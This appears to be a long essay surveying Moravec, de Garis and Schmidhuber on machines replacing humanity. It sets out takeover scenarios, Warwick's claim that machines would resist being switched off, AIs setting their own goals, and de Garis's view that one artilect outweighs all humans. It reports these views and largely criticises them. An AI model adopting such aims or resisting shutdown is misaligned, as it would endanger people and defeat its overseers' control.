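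The main restraint on Exes would be what Moravec called their constitutions. An Ex would often redesign most of itself, but it couldn't foresee all the effects of a change, so it would keep a core of time-tested principles that it rarely questioned. He expected Ex-humans to remain decent and Ex-companies to retain much of corporate law. Reputation would also help. An Ex could remember billions of others, whereas a person can keep up relationships with only about two hundred, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. Occasionally an Ex would alter its constitution slightly or borrow part of a neighbour's. Versions that worked well would spread, and very bad ones would die out with their owners.

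This kind of selection favours whatever helps an Ex survive and multiply. Honesty towards trading partners might help, but pensioners on Earth would have little to trade and no way to punish anyone who harmed them. However, an Ex would give up little by sparing them, since Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. It might decide that it would gain more from a reputation for leaving Earth alone than from taking it.

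### "Swift and painless"

In 1995 Moravec gave Platt a forecast that he thought had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming true. Machines in space would soon use up the available matter and sunlight. They would rarely fight, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". Instead they would compete mostly by thinking, and would make their parts ever smaller to get more thought out of the same material. They would eventually form a sphere of "cyberspace" inside a shell of robots, expanding towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

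The evidence suggests that Moravec did not change his mind, although this sounds different from the pension scheme. *The Age of Robots* leaves Earth as a garden for "the meek", but its summary also describes intelligent machines working "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". Moravec had already written "This is the end" in 1987, in a passage that *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes. In the same passage, he hoped that people could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants.

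In Moravec's scenario, human control of Earth was temporary, though it might last long enough for someone born in 2050 to live a full life under it. He suggested extending the police clauses so that Earth's companies would defend the planet against threats from space. But he also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", in which case the defenders would fall further behind every year.

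Platt explains "swift and painless" by saying that the machines would be so far ahead of us that we wouldn't know what hit us. That would make the end surprising but not necessarily painless, since animals that lose their forest to a bulldozer don't know what hit them either, and many of them die slowly. An extract from Moravec's book in progress, printed with Blair's interview, gives a better explanation. The bubble of cyberspace travels as fast as any warning of its approach and memorises everything it consumes. The beings it absorbs may go on living "as if nothing had happened", unaware that they have become simulations. Moravec calculated from the physical limits on storing information that the matter of one human body could hold the living worlds of a thousand galaxies, so there would be plenty of room for us.

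Moravec told Platt that the machines would be interested in people, just as people are interested in the origins of life, and that keeping us would take very few of their resources. They might also re-create the dead by tracing atomic events backwards in time. He expected them to do this so often that he thought we are probably already living in a simulation. For example, if machines re-create our world 99 times, only one in a hundred people with our experiences lives in the original.

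However, people re-created out of historical curiosity would not necessarily have a pleasant afterlife, because anyone who wanted to study human civilisation in every detail would have to re-create its wars and plagues too.

When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec objected to the word. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not mean our extinction any more than children mean the extinction of their parents. The publisher's summary of Moravec's *Robot* adds that we will want the machines to surpass us because they are our children. The analogy is limited, since parents die but their children don't usually cause it. In 2026, according to Huxiu, Moravec still saw replacement as a natural change of generations and not an evil, though he conceded that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, a reference to Oedipus, who killed his father.

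Moravec also gave Platt reasons for wanting change. One was boredom, since he thought people had already played out most of the interesting scenarios in the "same old human soap opera". Another was that humans in their present form would eventually face something they couldn't survive, such as a comet strike or an incurable disease. This second reason doesn't justify replacing humans, because in *The Age of Robots* machines bring the asteroids that threaten Earth under control while people are still alive and drawing pensions.

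Moravec told Platt that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people". When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want any of this, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He then said that he only wanted to give people a choice, because nobody would have to buy a robot or upgrade it. These statements are compatible, since every purchase could be voluntary without anyone having chosen the outcome. A family that never bought a robot would still meet the same bubble of cyberspace as everyone else.

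### Is a person a pattern?

Moravec thought people could also avoid being left behind by becoming machines themselves. In his view, long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring stupidly at superintelligent machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. In *After Life*, he described an operation to upload a person's mind, or transfer it from the brain to a machine, while the patient stays awake.

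In Moravec's scenario, a robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, maps the top layer of tissue and records its signals. It writes a program that imitates the layer and adjusts the program until the two sets of signals match almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that makes the program's signals override those of the tissue, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

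This counts as survival only if a person can continue to exist in a different material. In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that a person is a pattern, the process that goes on in the head and body, and that it doesn't matter what that process runs on. He pointed out that our bodies replace most of their atoms over the years, and we don't conclude that we have died. The slow operation makes the idea easier to accept because the patient never loses consciousness and there is no obvious moment of death.

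If the pattern is all that matters, though, the operation needn't be slow. A machine that recorded the whole brain in an instant and destroyed it would preserve the pattern just as well, yet many people who might accept the gradual procedure would refuse the instant one. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list drawn up for his recent interview, asks whether gradual replacement solves the problem of identity or only makes a copy psychologically easier to accept. Moravec was happy to allow copies, and imagined several versions of a person having separate adventures and merging their memories afterwards. But if two versions wake up with equal claims to be the patient, survival can't mean quite what it meant before the operation.

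If Moravec's pattern theory is true, people survive when they are uploaded or when cyberspace absorbs and simulates them accurately. But the theory doesn't support his consolation that robots in general are a continuation of us. A robot that has learned all of human science and literature does not contain the pattern of a particular bus driver in Pittsburgh, so if she dies without being copied, she does not survive, even on Moravec's own theory.

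If a person is a pattern, as this theory holds, even people who upload might not survive for long. Moravec expected uploaded minds to swap memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences. Each person's pattern would gradually dissolve into others, even if the process was enjoyable. He wrote that "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning" as fragments of minds combined and separated again.

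### Penrose on minds without awareness

The mathematician Roger Penrose called the brain operation "horrific". In *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, he suggested that the patient's awareness might fade away without the patient noticing. A person can lose a small part of the brain and feel no different, and each further loss leaves less of the mind to notice the next one. Some stroke patients, for example, are unaware that they have lost half their field of vision.

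Moravec's button wouldn't show whether the patient had lost anything, because the program sends the same signals as the tissue and the patient would report no difference either way. But it is also hard to say what would have faded, since the patient would go on describing colours and pains exactly as before.

Penrose also complained that Moravec never told readers how controversial his view of the mind was. Penrose agreed that if the right computation is enough to produce consciousness, people would eventually have to face something like the future Moravec described. But the philosopher John Searle held that a computer could imitate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing. If Searle was right, computers would take over anyway, and "insentient robots" would rule whatever consciousness was left. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computation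 can reproduce, and therefore that computers would never truly understand anything and people would stay in charge.

Programs that prove new theorems count against Penrose's view, though he could still deny that they understand their proofs. The possibility Searle raised is more troubling for successionists, because if he was right, Moravec's forecast could come true in every outward detail with no conscious being left to enjoy the result.

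Moravec responded to both Penrose and Searle. He published a letter to Penrose in 1992 and reviewed his later book, *Shadows of the Mind*, in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995). In that book, Penrose uses a theorem in logic to argue that human understanding goes beyond computation. In his best-known argument, Searle imagines a man who holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Moravec called this absurd in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (Moravec, 1999), because the man might need 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes for each second of intelligent conversation. Those numbers are a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the man in the room, but they don't show that the process as a whole would understand Chinese.

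Moravec gave Platt a different argument, asking how anyone could prove that a robot that claimed and seemed to be conscious was not. This is a fair reply to people who are certain that machines can't be conscious, but to welcome a future that contains only machines, we would want some positive reason to think that they are conscious. He came closest to giving one when he told Blair that a robot would need models of other people's emotions, and could apply them to its own behaviour and conclude "I was afraid". That explains why a robot might say it was afraid, but doesn't show that it would feel fear.

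Penrose had the stronger case on resurrecting the dead. He called the idea of computing the past in full detail "a total misconception", because nobody could measure the present accurately enough, however powerful the computers. Tiny errors in the measured positions of air molecules, for example, grow with every collision. The objection doesn't affect the version in which cyberspace records people while they are still alive, but it rules out resurrecting anyone who dies before then.

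### Weizenbaum's comparison and Joy's remedy

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the remark without Weizenbaum's reasons or any reply from Moravec. The remark is unfair as a judgement of Moravec's intentions, since he wished nobody harm and wanted everyone to have a pension.

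It makes more sense as a warning about contempt. Platt notes that Moravec wrote of "Earth's small-minded biological natives" in his next manuscript. In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in a genetically improved human over a robot. A reader who comes to see people as obsolete may care less about what happens to them.

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Moravec's forecasts seriously, and they appalled him. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*, he quoted a passage from *Robot* about the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He expected taxes and laws to give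 humans some respite.

Joy didn't think breathing room was enough. He doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and he thought the robots would in no sense be our children. He urged people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

In 1995 Moravec had rejected a more drastic remedy than Joy's, telling Platt that most people would starve if technology went backwards. Joy wanted to abandon only some lines of research, which would not take away tractors or fertiliser. Moravec also said that people like him had hardly any influence on progress, and were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". That may be true of individual researchers, but Joy wanted whole societies to agree on limits, and governments have more power to stop a technology than a single roboticist does.

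## Why did de Garis favour building artilects while predicting a war over them?

A decade before Joy urged people to give up the most dangerous technologies, Hugo de Garis began to wonder what would happen if many people demanded this and many others refused. He came to expect a war that would kill billions, but he still favoured building the machines because he thought a single one would be worth more than the whole human race.

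De Garis called these machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an *AI Magazine* article, de Garis (1989) forecast that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain has real ones within a generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He expected twenty-first-century politics to centre on who or what would be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the "artilect debate".

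In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom might lead. He considered artilects potentially harder to control than bombs, which have no intelligence. An artilect would experiment on its own design and keep the changes that worked. It would need a standard to judge whether a change had worked, but it would have no higher standard for judging changes to its highest standards. Evolution selects for survival, and de Garis suspected that artilects might end up using survival as their standard too. Later versions could then lose any sympathy for people that engineers had built into the first artilects. De Garis thought that a machine that stayed obedient was not an artilect, whereas Moravec trusted built-in laws to restrain machines on Earth for a while.

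De Garis also made the case for building artilects in the 1990 paper. He asked whether a ban on them, if governments managed to impose one, should last for ever, or whether humanity had a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution". He called the people who would accept this duty Cosmists, after the cosmos, and their opponents Terras (later Terrans), after the Earth. He expected the two groups to fight, but he also looked for ways to avoid war. A world government could enforce a ban, or the Cosmists could be sent to build their artilects on a distant planet, though he saw that the artilects might come back.

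By 2001 de Garis had given up looking for a realistic way to avoid the war. In *The Artilect War*, a draft from that year of a book published in 2005, he wrote that he lay awake trying to find one and had not succeeded. His 2008 conference paper of the same title sets out the whole argument in a few pages.

### Evolving a brain

De Garis was trying to build the artilects' ancestors himself. For his doctorate in Brussels he evolved small neural networks of 16 artificial neurons, each of which sent signals to all 16, making 256 connections. Eight binary digits set the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 ones and zeros described a complete network. To teach a pair of stick legs to walk, a computer generated 100 random strings, let each network move the legs, and measured how far they got. It copied the best strings with a few random changes, swapped sections between them and discarded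 the worst. After hundreds of rounds, this procedure can produce a network that makes the legs walk quite well, even though nobody designed it or needs to understand how it works.

De Garis then planned to evolve thousands of networks, each to do one job, and connect them into a brain. In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, he announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. An engineer named Michael Korkin built him a computer that could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds. It could handle 75 million neurons, which de Garis called "only one order of magnitude off". He admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show. His team was evolving modules for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down, and the modules did not always evolve as planned. People would still have to decide what each of the 64,000 modules should do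 and connect them by hand.

The brain was meant for a robot kitten called Robokoneko. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes Robokoneko as a step towards an artificial human brain. De Garis's next employer, the Brussels laboratory Starlab, went bankrupt in 2001. In 2008 he started again in China with 3 million yuan and a plan for 15,000 modules. He retired two years later and took up mathematics and physics, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), the page for an interview that covered the coming struggle over artilects.

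The networks behind today's AI mostly learn by another method, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. De Garis's failure is only weak evidence against his forecast, since he always said that others would succeed if he did not. But his method shaped his fears, because someone who expects engineers to evolve artilects by trial and error has good reason to think nobody will be able to predict what they do.

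### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists find human concerns pathetic because people live for only about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Artilects could travel through the universe, understand it and live for ever. De Garis said it would be a "cosmic tragedy" to stop at the human level when something so much greater is possible. He also thought Cosmism would appeal to scientists who had given up traditional religion but still felt religious impulses.

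De Garis also listed human curiosity, the economic value of intelligent robots and the rivalry between the American and Chinese militaries as Cosmist arguments. These are reasons to expect artilects rather than to welcome them.

The Terrans reply that artilects might treat people as people treat mosquitoes. A mosquito is a complex creature that took billions of years to evolve, and we swat it without a thought. Artilects might respect us as their parents, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them. Terrans don't need to insist on zero risk, because a one in ten chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They would also call the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it, and even someone who thought artilects would be magnificent could accept that complaint.

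The third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Minsky similarly hoped that people would merge with machines. Some Cyborgs argue that if everyone became an artilect, there would be nobody left to fight. De Garis thought this naive, because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate.

He also doubted that much of the human would remain. He estimated that a computer the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the capacity of a brain, and he imagined a mother adding such a grain to her newborn's brain. The child would then use only about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts, and a Terran would say that the mother had killed her baby and put an artilect in its place. A trillionth of such a mind could still be a complete human mind, so the arithmetic doesn't prove the Terran right. But the example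 shows why Terrans would find Cyborgs as frightening as artilects and harder to spot.

### Why the Terrans would strike first

De Garis predicted a war because he thought the Terrans would have to act before artilects were built. Until then, they could hope to defeat the Cosmists. Afterwards, they would face minds trillions of times more capable than their own, so they couldn't wait to find out whether artilects were friendly. He expected the Terrans to decide that killing a few million Cosmists was better than risking billions of lives. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance.

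De Garis described how the war might come about. Household robots get cleverer every year until their owners become alarmed. Political parties form over whether to build artilects, then people start assassinating the heads of robot companies and burning down factories. Finally the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who fight back.

Fear of a rival's future strength has started wars before, but it doesn't always do so. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and some people called for an attack while there was still time, but the United States never launched one. De Garis compared the artilect dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, whose two leading powers never fought each other in a full-scale war. He would answer that an artilect war would be about the survival of the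 species, not just of countries, as in earlier wars. But he had described in his 1990 paper a nuclear war in which billions would die, so the stakes of the Cold War were not much smaller.

For war to follow, the Terrans would also have to lack a better way to stop the Cosmists. In de Garis's story, the Terrans already control the world government when the killing starts. They could use that power to shut chip factories, inspect computing centres and arrest people who broke the law. It would be hard to build an asteroid-sized artilect in secret, though inspectors might well miss one that fits in a hand.

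It is also unclear who would be on which side. De Garis expected Cosmism to take hold in the defence ministries of both the United States and China, because neither could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. In that case the most likely war is between the two countries, with Terran protesters in both.

De Garis wrote that there are only two options, to build artilects or not to build them. But his own plan required a third, because he wanted work on artificial brains to continue for another thirty or forty years, while they were useful and not yet dangerous. If machines can be useful before they become dangerous, a treaty could try to keep everyone at that stage. Countries might cheat, and the line between useful and dangerous machines might be hard to draw, but an imperfect ban could still delay artilects long enough to remove the reason for a first strike.

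De Garis found some evidence of a divided humanity in his own lectures. He would end by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. His audiences had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard him give it, so their votes are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. He also noticed that most of them were, like him, highly ambivalent, and people who can see both sides may be the least likely to kill for one of them.

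### The graph of the dead

De Garis used the word "gigadeath" for a war with billions of deaths. This refers to people killed by other people in the fight over artilects, and any killing by the artilects themselves would come on top. To get the number, de Garis drew a graph of the death tolls of major wars:

| War | Deaths, according to de Garis |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1 million |
| First World War | 20 million |
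| Second World War | 50–100 million |
| Artilect war, late twenty-first century | Billions |

He gave no formula, but the extrapolation is easy to reproduce. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, about 130 years, the death toll rose between fiftyfold and a hundredfold. If it rises as much again over the next 130 years, a major war in the 2070s would kill between

50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion

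and

100 million × 100 = 10 billion people.

The second figure is larger than the present population of the world.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Historians often put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. Starting from 5 million, the rise is only tenfold to twentyfold, and the same calculation gives 500 million to 2 billion deaths.

Three wars are also too few to establish a trend, and this one would disappear if different wars were chosen. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, about as many as the First World War, and it ended half a century earlier. No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War. De Garis could say that his graph covers only major wars and that we haven't had one lately, but then the graph is no evidence about whether another will happen.

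In his online essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) extrapolated from a different number, the 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century, but a total for one century can't show a trend. By 2008 he had raised the figure to about 300 million.

The graph amounts to a claim that people will invent deadlier weapons and use them. It is easy to believe that they will invent them. But countries have had enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people for most of the period since 1945, and they have not used them in war since that year. A war over artilects could kill billions of people if it went nuclear, but that is clear without the graph. The forecast depends on the argument that the Terrans would have to strike first.

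### "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist"

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing, until his friends called him a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to choose. In the 2001 draft he wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He described himself as publicly Terran, because he was raising the alarm, and privately Cosmist. His ultimate goal was for at least part of humanity to build "truly godlike artilects". The book published in 2005 takes the same position.

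De Garis said that a complete Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He wanted to warn people because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop the Cosmists. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might call him the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He expected to die peacefully before the war happened, but he feared for his grandchildren.

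His timetable favoured the Cosmists, whether or not he intended it to. He wanted humanity to decide whether to build artilects once artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than people. By then, on his own forecast, these brains would be the basis of the world's largest industry and of every major army, and stopping them would be very difficult. A Terran who took his warning seriously would want to decide much sooner.

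### What is an artilect worth?

De Garis accepted the risk because he valued artilects far more than humans. In his online essay, he wrote that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than artilects never being born, and admitted that this was monstrous "in human terms". He wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. In the book draft, he had put the number at a trillion trillion.

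De Garis didn't explain either number, but both match his estimates of computing speed. He estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ signals per second. In the 2008 paper, a hand-sized artilect performs 10⁴⁰ operations per second and an asteroid-sized one performs 10⁵². The first is a trillion trillion times as fast as the brain, and the second is a trillion trillion trillion times as fast.

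Speed is a strange measure of a life's worth, because by de Garis's own figures the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the speed of a human brain, and nobody thought that switching one off was like killing someone. Most of us also don't think that a brilliant physicist's life is worth more than her slower neighbour's, so even if de Garis replied that speed matters only because it makes intelligence possible, we would need some other reason to rank an artilect above a person. A richer conscious life might be one. De Garis argued that conscious machines must be possible, because a pregnant woman's body turns the molecules of her food into a conscious baby. This somewhat supports the idea that an artificial copy of a human could be conscious, but an artilect that had redesigned itself many times would no longer be much like a copy.

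The comparison also treats a failure to create someone as a loss on the same scale as a death. If nobody builds an artilect, no artilect exists to lose anything, whereas the victims of a war lose everything they have. Some philosophers do think that failing to create a happy being is a loss, but even they might hesitate over numbers this large. If one artilect is worth a trillion trillion trillion people, then a one in a trillion trillion chance of creating it would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth, and that reasoning could justify almost any crime as a step towards building it.

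De Garis defended his preference for building artilects with a story about bacteria. An alien with godlike powers visits Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled, and alters its DNA so that nothing more complex can ever evolve, including plants, animals and the Beethoven who wrote the Ninth Symphony. Most people would call that a tragedy, even though multicellular creatures ate enormous numbers of bacteria. De Garis thought that artilects might produce something as far beyond Beethoven as Beethoven is beyond bacteria.

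The story makes it easier to see why someone might want more than humanity in the universe. But the bacteria lost very little, since they can't plan or worry about their descendants, and they still exist in vast numbers. The alien's change is also permanent, so the story is an argument against a permanent ban, but not against waiting a few centuries. De Garis also insisted that people are too stupid to recognise the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth Symphony, in which case they can't know that it would be worth dying for.

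De Garis's welcome was much starker than Moravec's, which depended on seeing the machines as humanity's children. De Garis compared communication between an artilect and a human to communication between a human and a rock. He could still call artilects the destiny of the human species because he valued them for what they would be, whether or not they resembled us.

### Flake, prophet or preacher?

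De Garis knew that people found his ideas hard to take seriously. When he tried to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher, to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he was not sure where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

*Why robots won't rule the world* (Malcolm, 2000) is a web page of arguments against machine takeover in general. Chris Malcolm was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously, and thought it worth explaining why it was "silly". That verdict looks too sweeping now that machines outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, but it does fit some of de Garis's details. De Garis expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and commercial memory chips still use far more atoms per bit.

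Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, came closer to agreeing with de Garis. In a 1997 book he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover was almost inevitable. He thought companies would automate for profit and armies for military advantage, and that machines that happened to develop a will to survive would resist being switched off. But the danger he described comes from the machines and doesn't depend on a war between Cosmists and Terrans. If he was right that people may be unable to stop the machines, a Terran first strike might come too late or never come.

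After reading an interview with de Garis in *Wired*, the programmer Hal Finney compared him with Moravec in an online message, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). Finney noted that both men expected the builders of superintelligence to leave for space. In Moravec's account, those in space and those on Earth then leave each other alone for some time. In de Garis's, the Terrans chase the fleeing Cosmists, and both sides race to build weapons. De Garis's account is more convincing in one respect, because Moravec himself expected the machines in space to expand back towards Earth eventually, which would give Terrans who believed him good reason to chase them. Finney also observed that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million neurons, was still far from building machines that could take over.

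Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, reads the artilect war as a religious apocalypse. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a wider movement they call Apocalyptic AI, led by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with de Garis among the minor contributors. Its members feel trapped in slow brains and mortal bodies, and look forward to a glorious new world of computation that people will enter by uploading their minds. According to Geraci, this story has the same structure as Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history of race and colonialism.

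De Garis called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with religious awe, so he would hardly have taken the comparison with religion as an insult. His scenario has gods and a final war, but it lacks the rescue that Geraci finds in Moravec and Kurzweil. The Cyborgs hope to become gods themselves, while the Cosmists, with whom de Garis sided, would build gods that might kill them. He thought building them would be worth that risk.

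## Why does Schmidhuber expect AI to leave Earth and spread through the galaxy?

Schmidhuber also expects machines to outgrow humanity and move into space, but unlike de Garis, he doesn't predict a war over it. He thinks the machines will leave because nearly everything they could use is in space, and that people will come to little harm because the machines will hardly care about them.

As a boy, Schmidhuber wanted to be a physicist, until he decided he could achieve more by building an artificial scientist cleverer than himself and then retiring. Schmidhuber (2024) recalls in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that his mother and his fellow students told him he was crazy. His 1987 thesis described programs that improve their own learning methods. His long short-term memory network later helped more than two billion phones recognise speech.

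### A two-billionth of the sunlight

Schmidhuber gave the fullest version of his argument in a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. It starts from resources. Earth catches only the sunlight that falls on a disc as wide as the planet, while the rest spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun. Earth's share is therefore about

(6,400 km)² ÷ (4 × (150,000,000 km)²) ≈ 1/2,200,000,000.

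Properly designed robots are well suited to space, which kills unprotected humans. Schmidhuber expects robot factories in the asteroid belt to build more robot factories, which would transform the solar system and then the galaxy. AIs are software, so they could travel by radio at the speed of light to any place that already had a receiver. Novelists invented warp drives so that their characters could cross the galaxy within a lifetime, but an AI could take as long as the trip required.

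Schmidhuber thinks people could not follow the AIs. A scanned human mind might also travel by radio, but it would have to compete with a huge variety of AIs, much as Moravec's emigrants would in space. He thinks uploaded people would need to change beyond recognition to keep up.

The physics is mostly sound, but it doesn't show that an AI would choose to leave Earth. Schmidhuber expects competition to favor AIs that do. In 2024 he argued that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never become as smart as those that have it. He had given a blunter version around 2011, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Once somebody publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, he wrote, users will give their AIs many different goals, and which goals help an AI multiply will depend on the available resources. Even if most AIs stayed on Earth, a few that aimed to expand would be enough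 to spread through the galaxy, because their copies would have the same aim.

This is persuasive as long as nobody stops the first self-copying factories. Schmidhuber thinks nobody can, because eight billion people have different opinions and the great powers fear falling behind, so there is no "us" to stop them. But somebody has to launch the first factory, so a government that wanted to keep them out of space would at least know to watch launches.

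If AI naturally spreads through space, machines from another civilisation should perhaps have reached us already. Schmidhuber discussed this problem in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. As a boy he wondered whether AIs were using up all the starlight in the voids between clusters of galaxies, but then he learned that gravity explains the voids. He also considered whether dark matter might be civilisations too efficient to leak any light, but that would make it hard to explain why our own galaxy still has visible stars. He now finds it plausible that we are the first, at least in our part of the universe, and concluded that we had better not "mess it up" with a nuclear war. Being first is also a reason not to rush to build AI, because a mistake in its goals could spread as far as the AI does.

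### From a date to a condition

Schmidhuber's timetable has varied. In a 2016 talk, he predicted that trillions of self-replicating factories would be operating in the asteroid belt in 2050. Futurism's headline, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, misreports him, since he expected colonizing the galaxy to take a few million years more. Growing from one factory to a trillion takes about 40 doublings. At the end of 2026, with 24 years left and no first factory built, the number of factories would have to double every seven months.

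By June 2017, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Schmidhuber expected AI to spread through the galaxy in only a few hundred thousand years, starting this century. Sending AIs by radio can't explain the faster schedule, because ships must first deliver the receivers. The far edge of the galaxy is roughly 75,000 light years away, so a ship would have to average a quarter of the speed of light to get there in 300,000 years, but only 2.5 per cent to do so in 3 million. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached less than 0.1 per cent of the speed of light, with help from the Sun's gravity.

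Schmidhuber has said that spreading through the rest of the universe will take AI billions of years (2017), a few "eons" of 13.8 billion years each (2018) or tens of billions of years (2024). The wording of the 2017 essay is the most careful because it refers only to the "reachable" universe. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a signal sent today would never reach most of the galaxies we can see.

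In a 2026 podcast interview, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber said that a new kind of life will begin once a robot can learn to operate all existing machines, because such robots could make more of their own kind. He expected them to work on the Moon too, but perhaps on Mercury first. The obstacle is the robots' bodies. Computing becomes about a million times cheaper every thirty years, whereas he thought walking robots had improved perhaps threefold in twenty-five years. Twenty years earlier, his lab had a baby-like robot that invented its own experiments, but after about three of them it would break a tendon or a finger and need a technician.

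Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Schmidhuber as saying that only the speed of light and the available computing power limit self-improvement. That may be true of software that rewrites itself, but he also says that a factory on Mercury would need robots with good hands.

### A reward for learning

Schmidhuber expects AIs to explore space as scientists do, because he has been building small artificial scientists since 1990. He calls the method artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent with two main parts. One part, the compressor, stores everything the agent has seen and done and looks for patterns that let it describe this history in fewer bits. The other part, the controller, chooses what to do next. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives

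curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

Suppose a robot drops some balls, and its video of them takes up 1,000 bits. The robot then learns that the balls all speed up at the same rate as they fall, so it can predict part of each picture from the earlier ones and doesn't need to store that part. If the video now takes up 900 bits, the robot's reward is 100, the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber sees the history of science the same way. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of falling apples and moving planets, and Einstein's theory then accounted for the small remaining deviations.

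Schmidhuber's first version of the agent, in 1990, rewarded it for prediction errors, so a screen of random noise could have held its attention for ever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. Under this rule, a robot in a dark room gets no reward, because it can already predict that the next picture will be black. It gets none from a screen of random noise either, because the noise takes 1,000 bits to describe both before and after learning. The newer agent therefore moves on from what it knows, what it can't learn, and anything that takes more effort to learn than something else would. Researchers are still working on the idea, and *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) cites many of his papers.

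Artificial curiosity is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is compression progress. The controller can also earn outside rewards, for example for charging its battery. Schmidhuber therefore works partly in Sutton's field, though he has criticised its usual methods. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he named the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto as the best example of a traditional approach that assumes an agent's present input contains everything it needs to know. A robot that needs information from a signpost it passed two corridors ago must also have a memory, as his own networks do.

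When Schmidhuber says that curious AIs set their own goals, he mostly means that they invent their own experiments. His PowerPlay method, from 2011, searches for the simplest problem that a system can't yet solve, changes the system so that it can, and checks that it can still solve the earlier ones. The system finds these problems itself because its designers chose to reward new skills. Even his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, makes a change only after proving that the change serves its existing goal. Inventing experiments is therefore very different from choosing what to value. If AIs come to disregard human aims, it will be because people gave them other goals or because AIs with other goals multiplied faster.

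### Is history converging on 2040?

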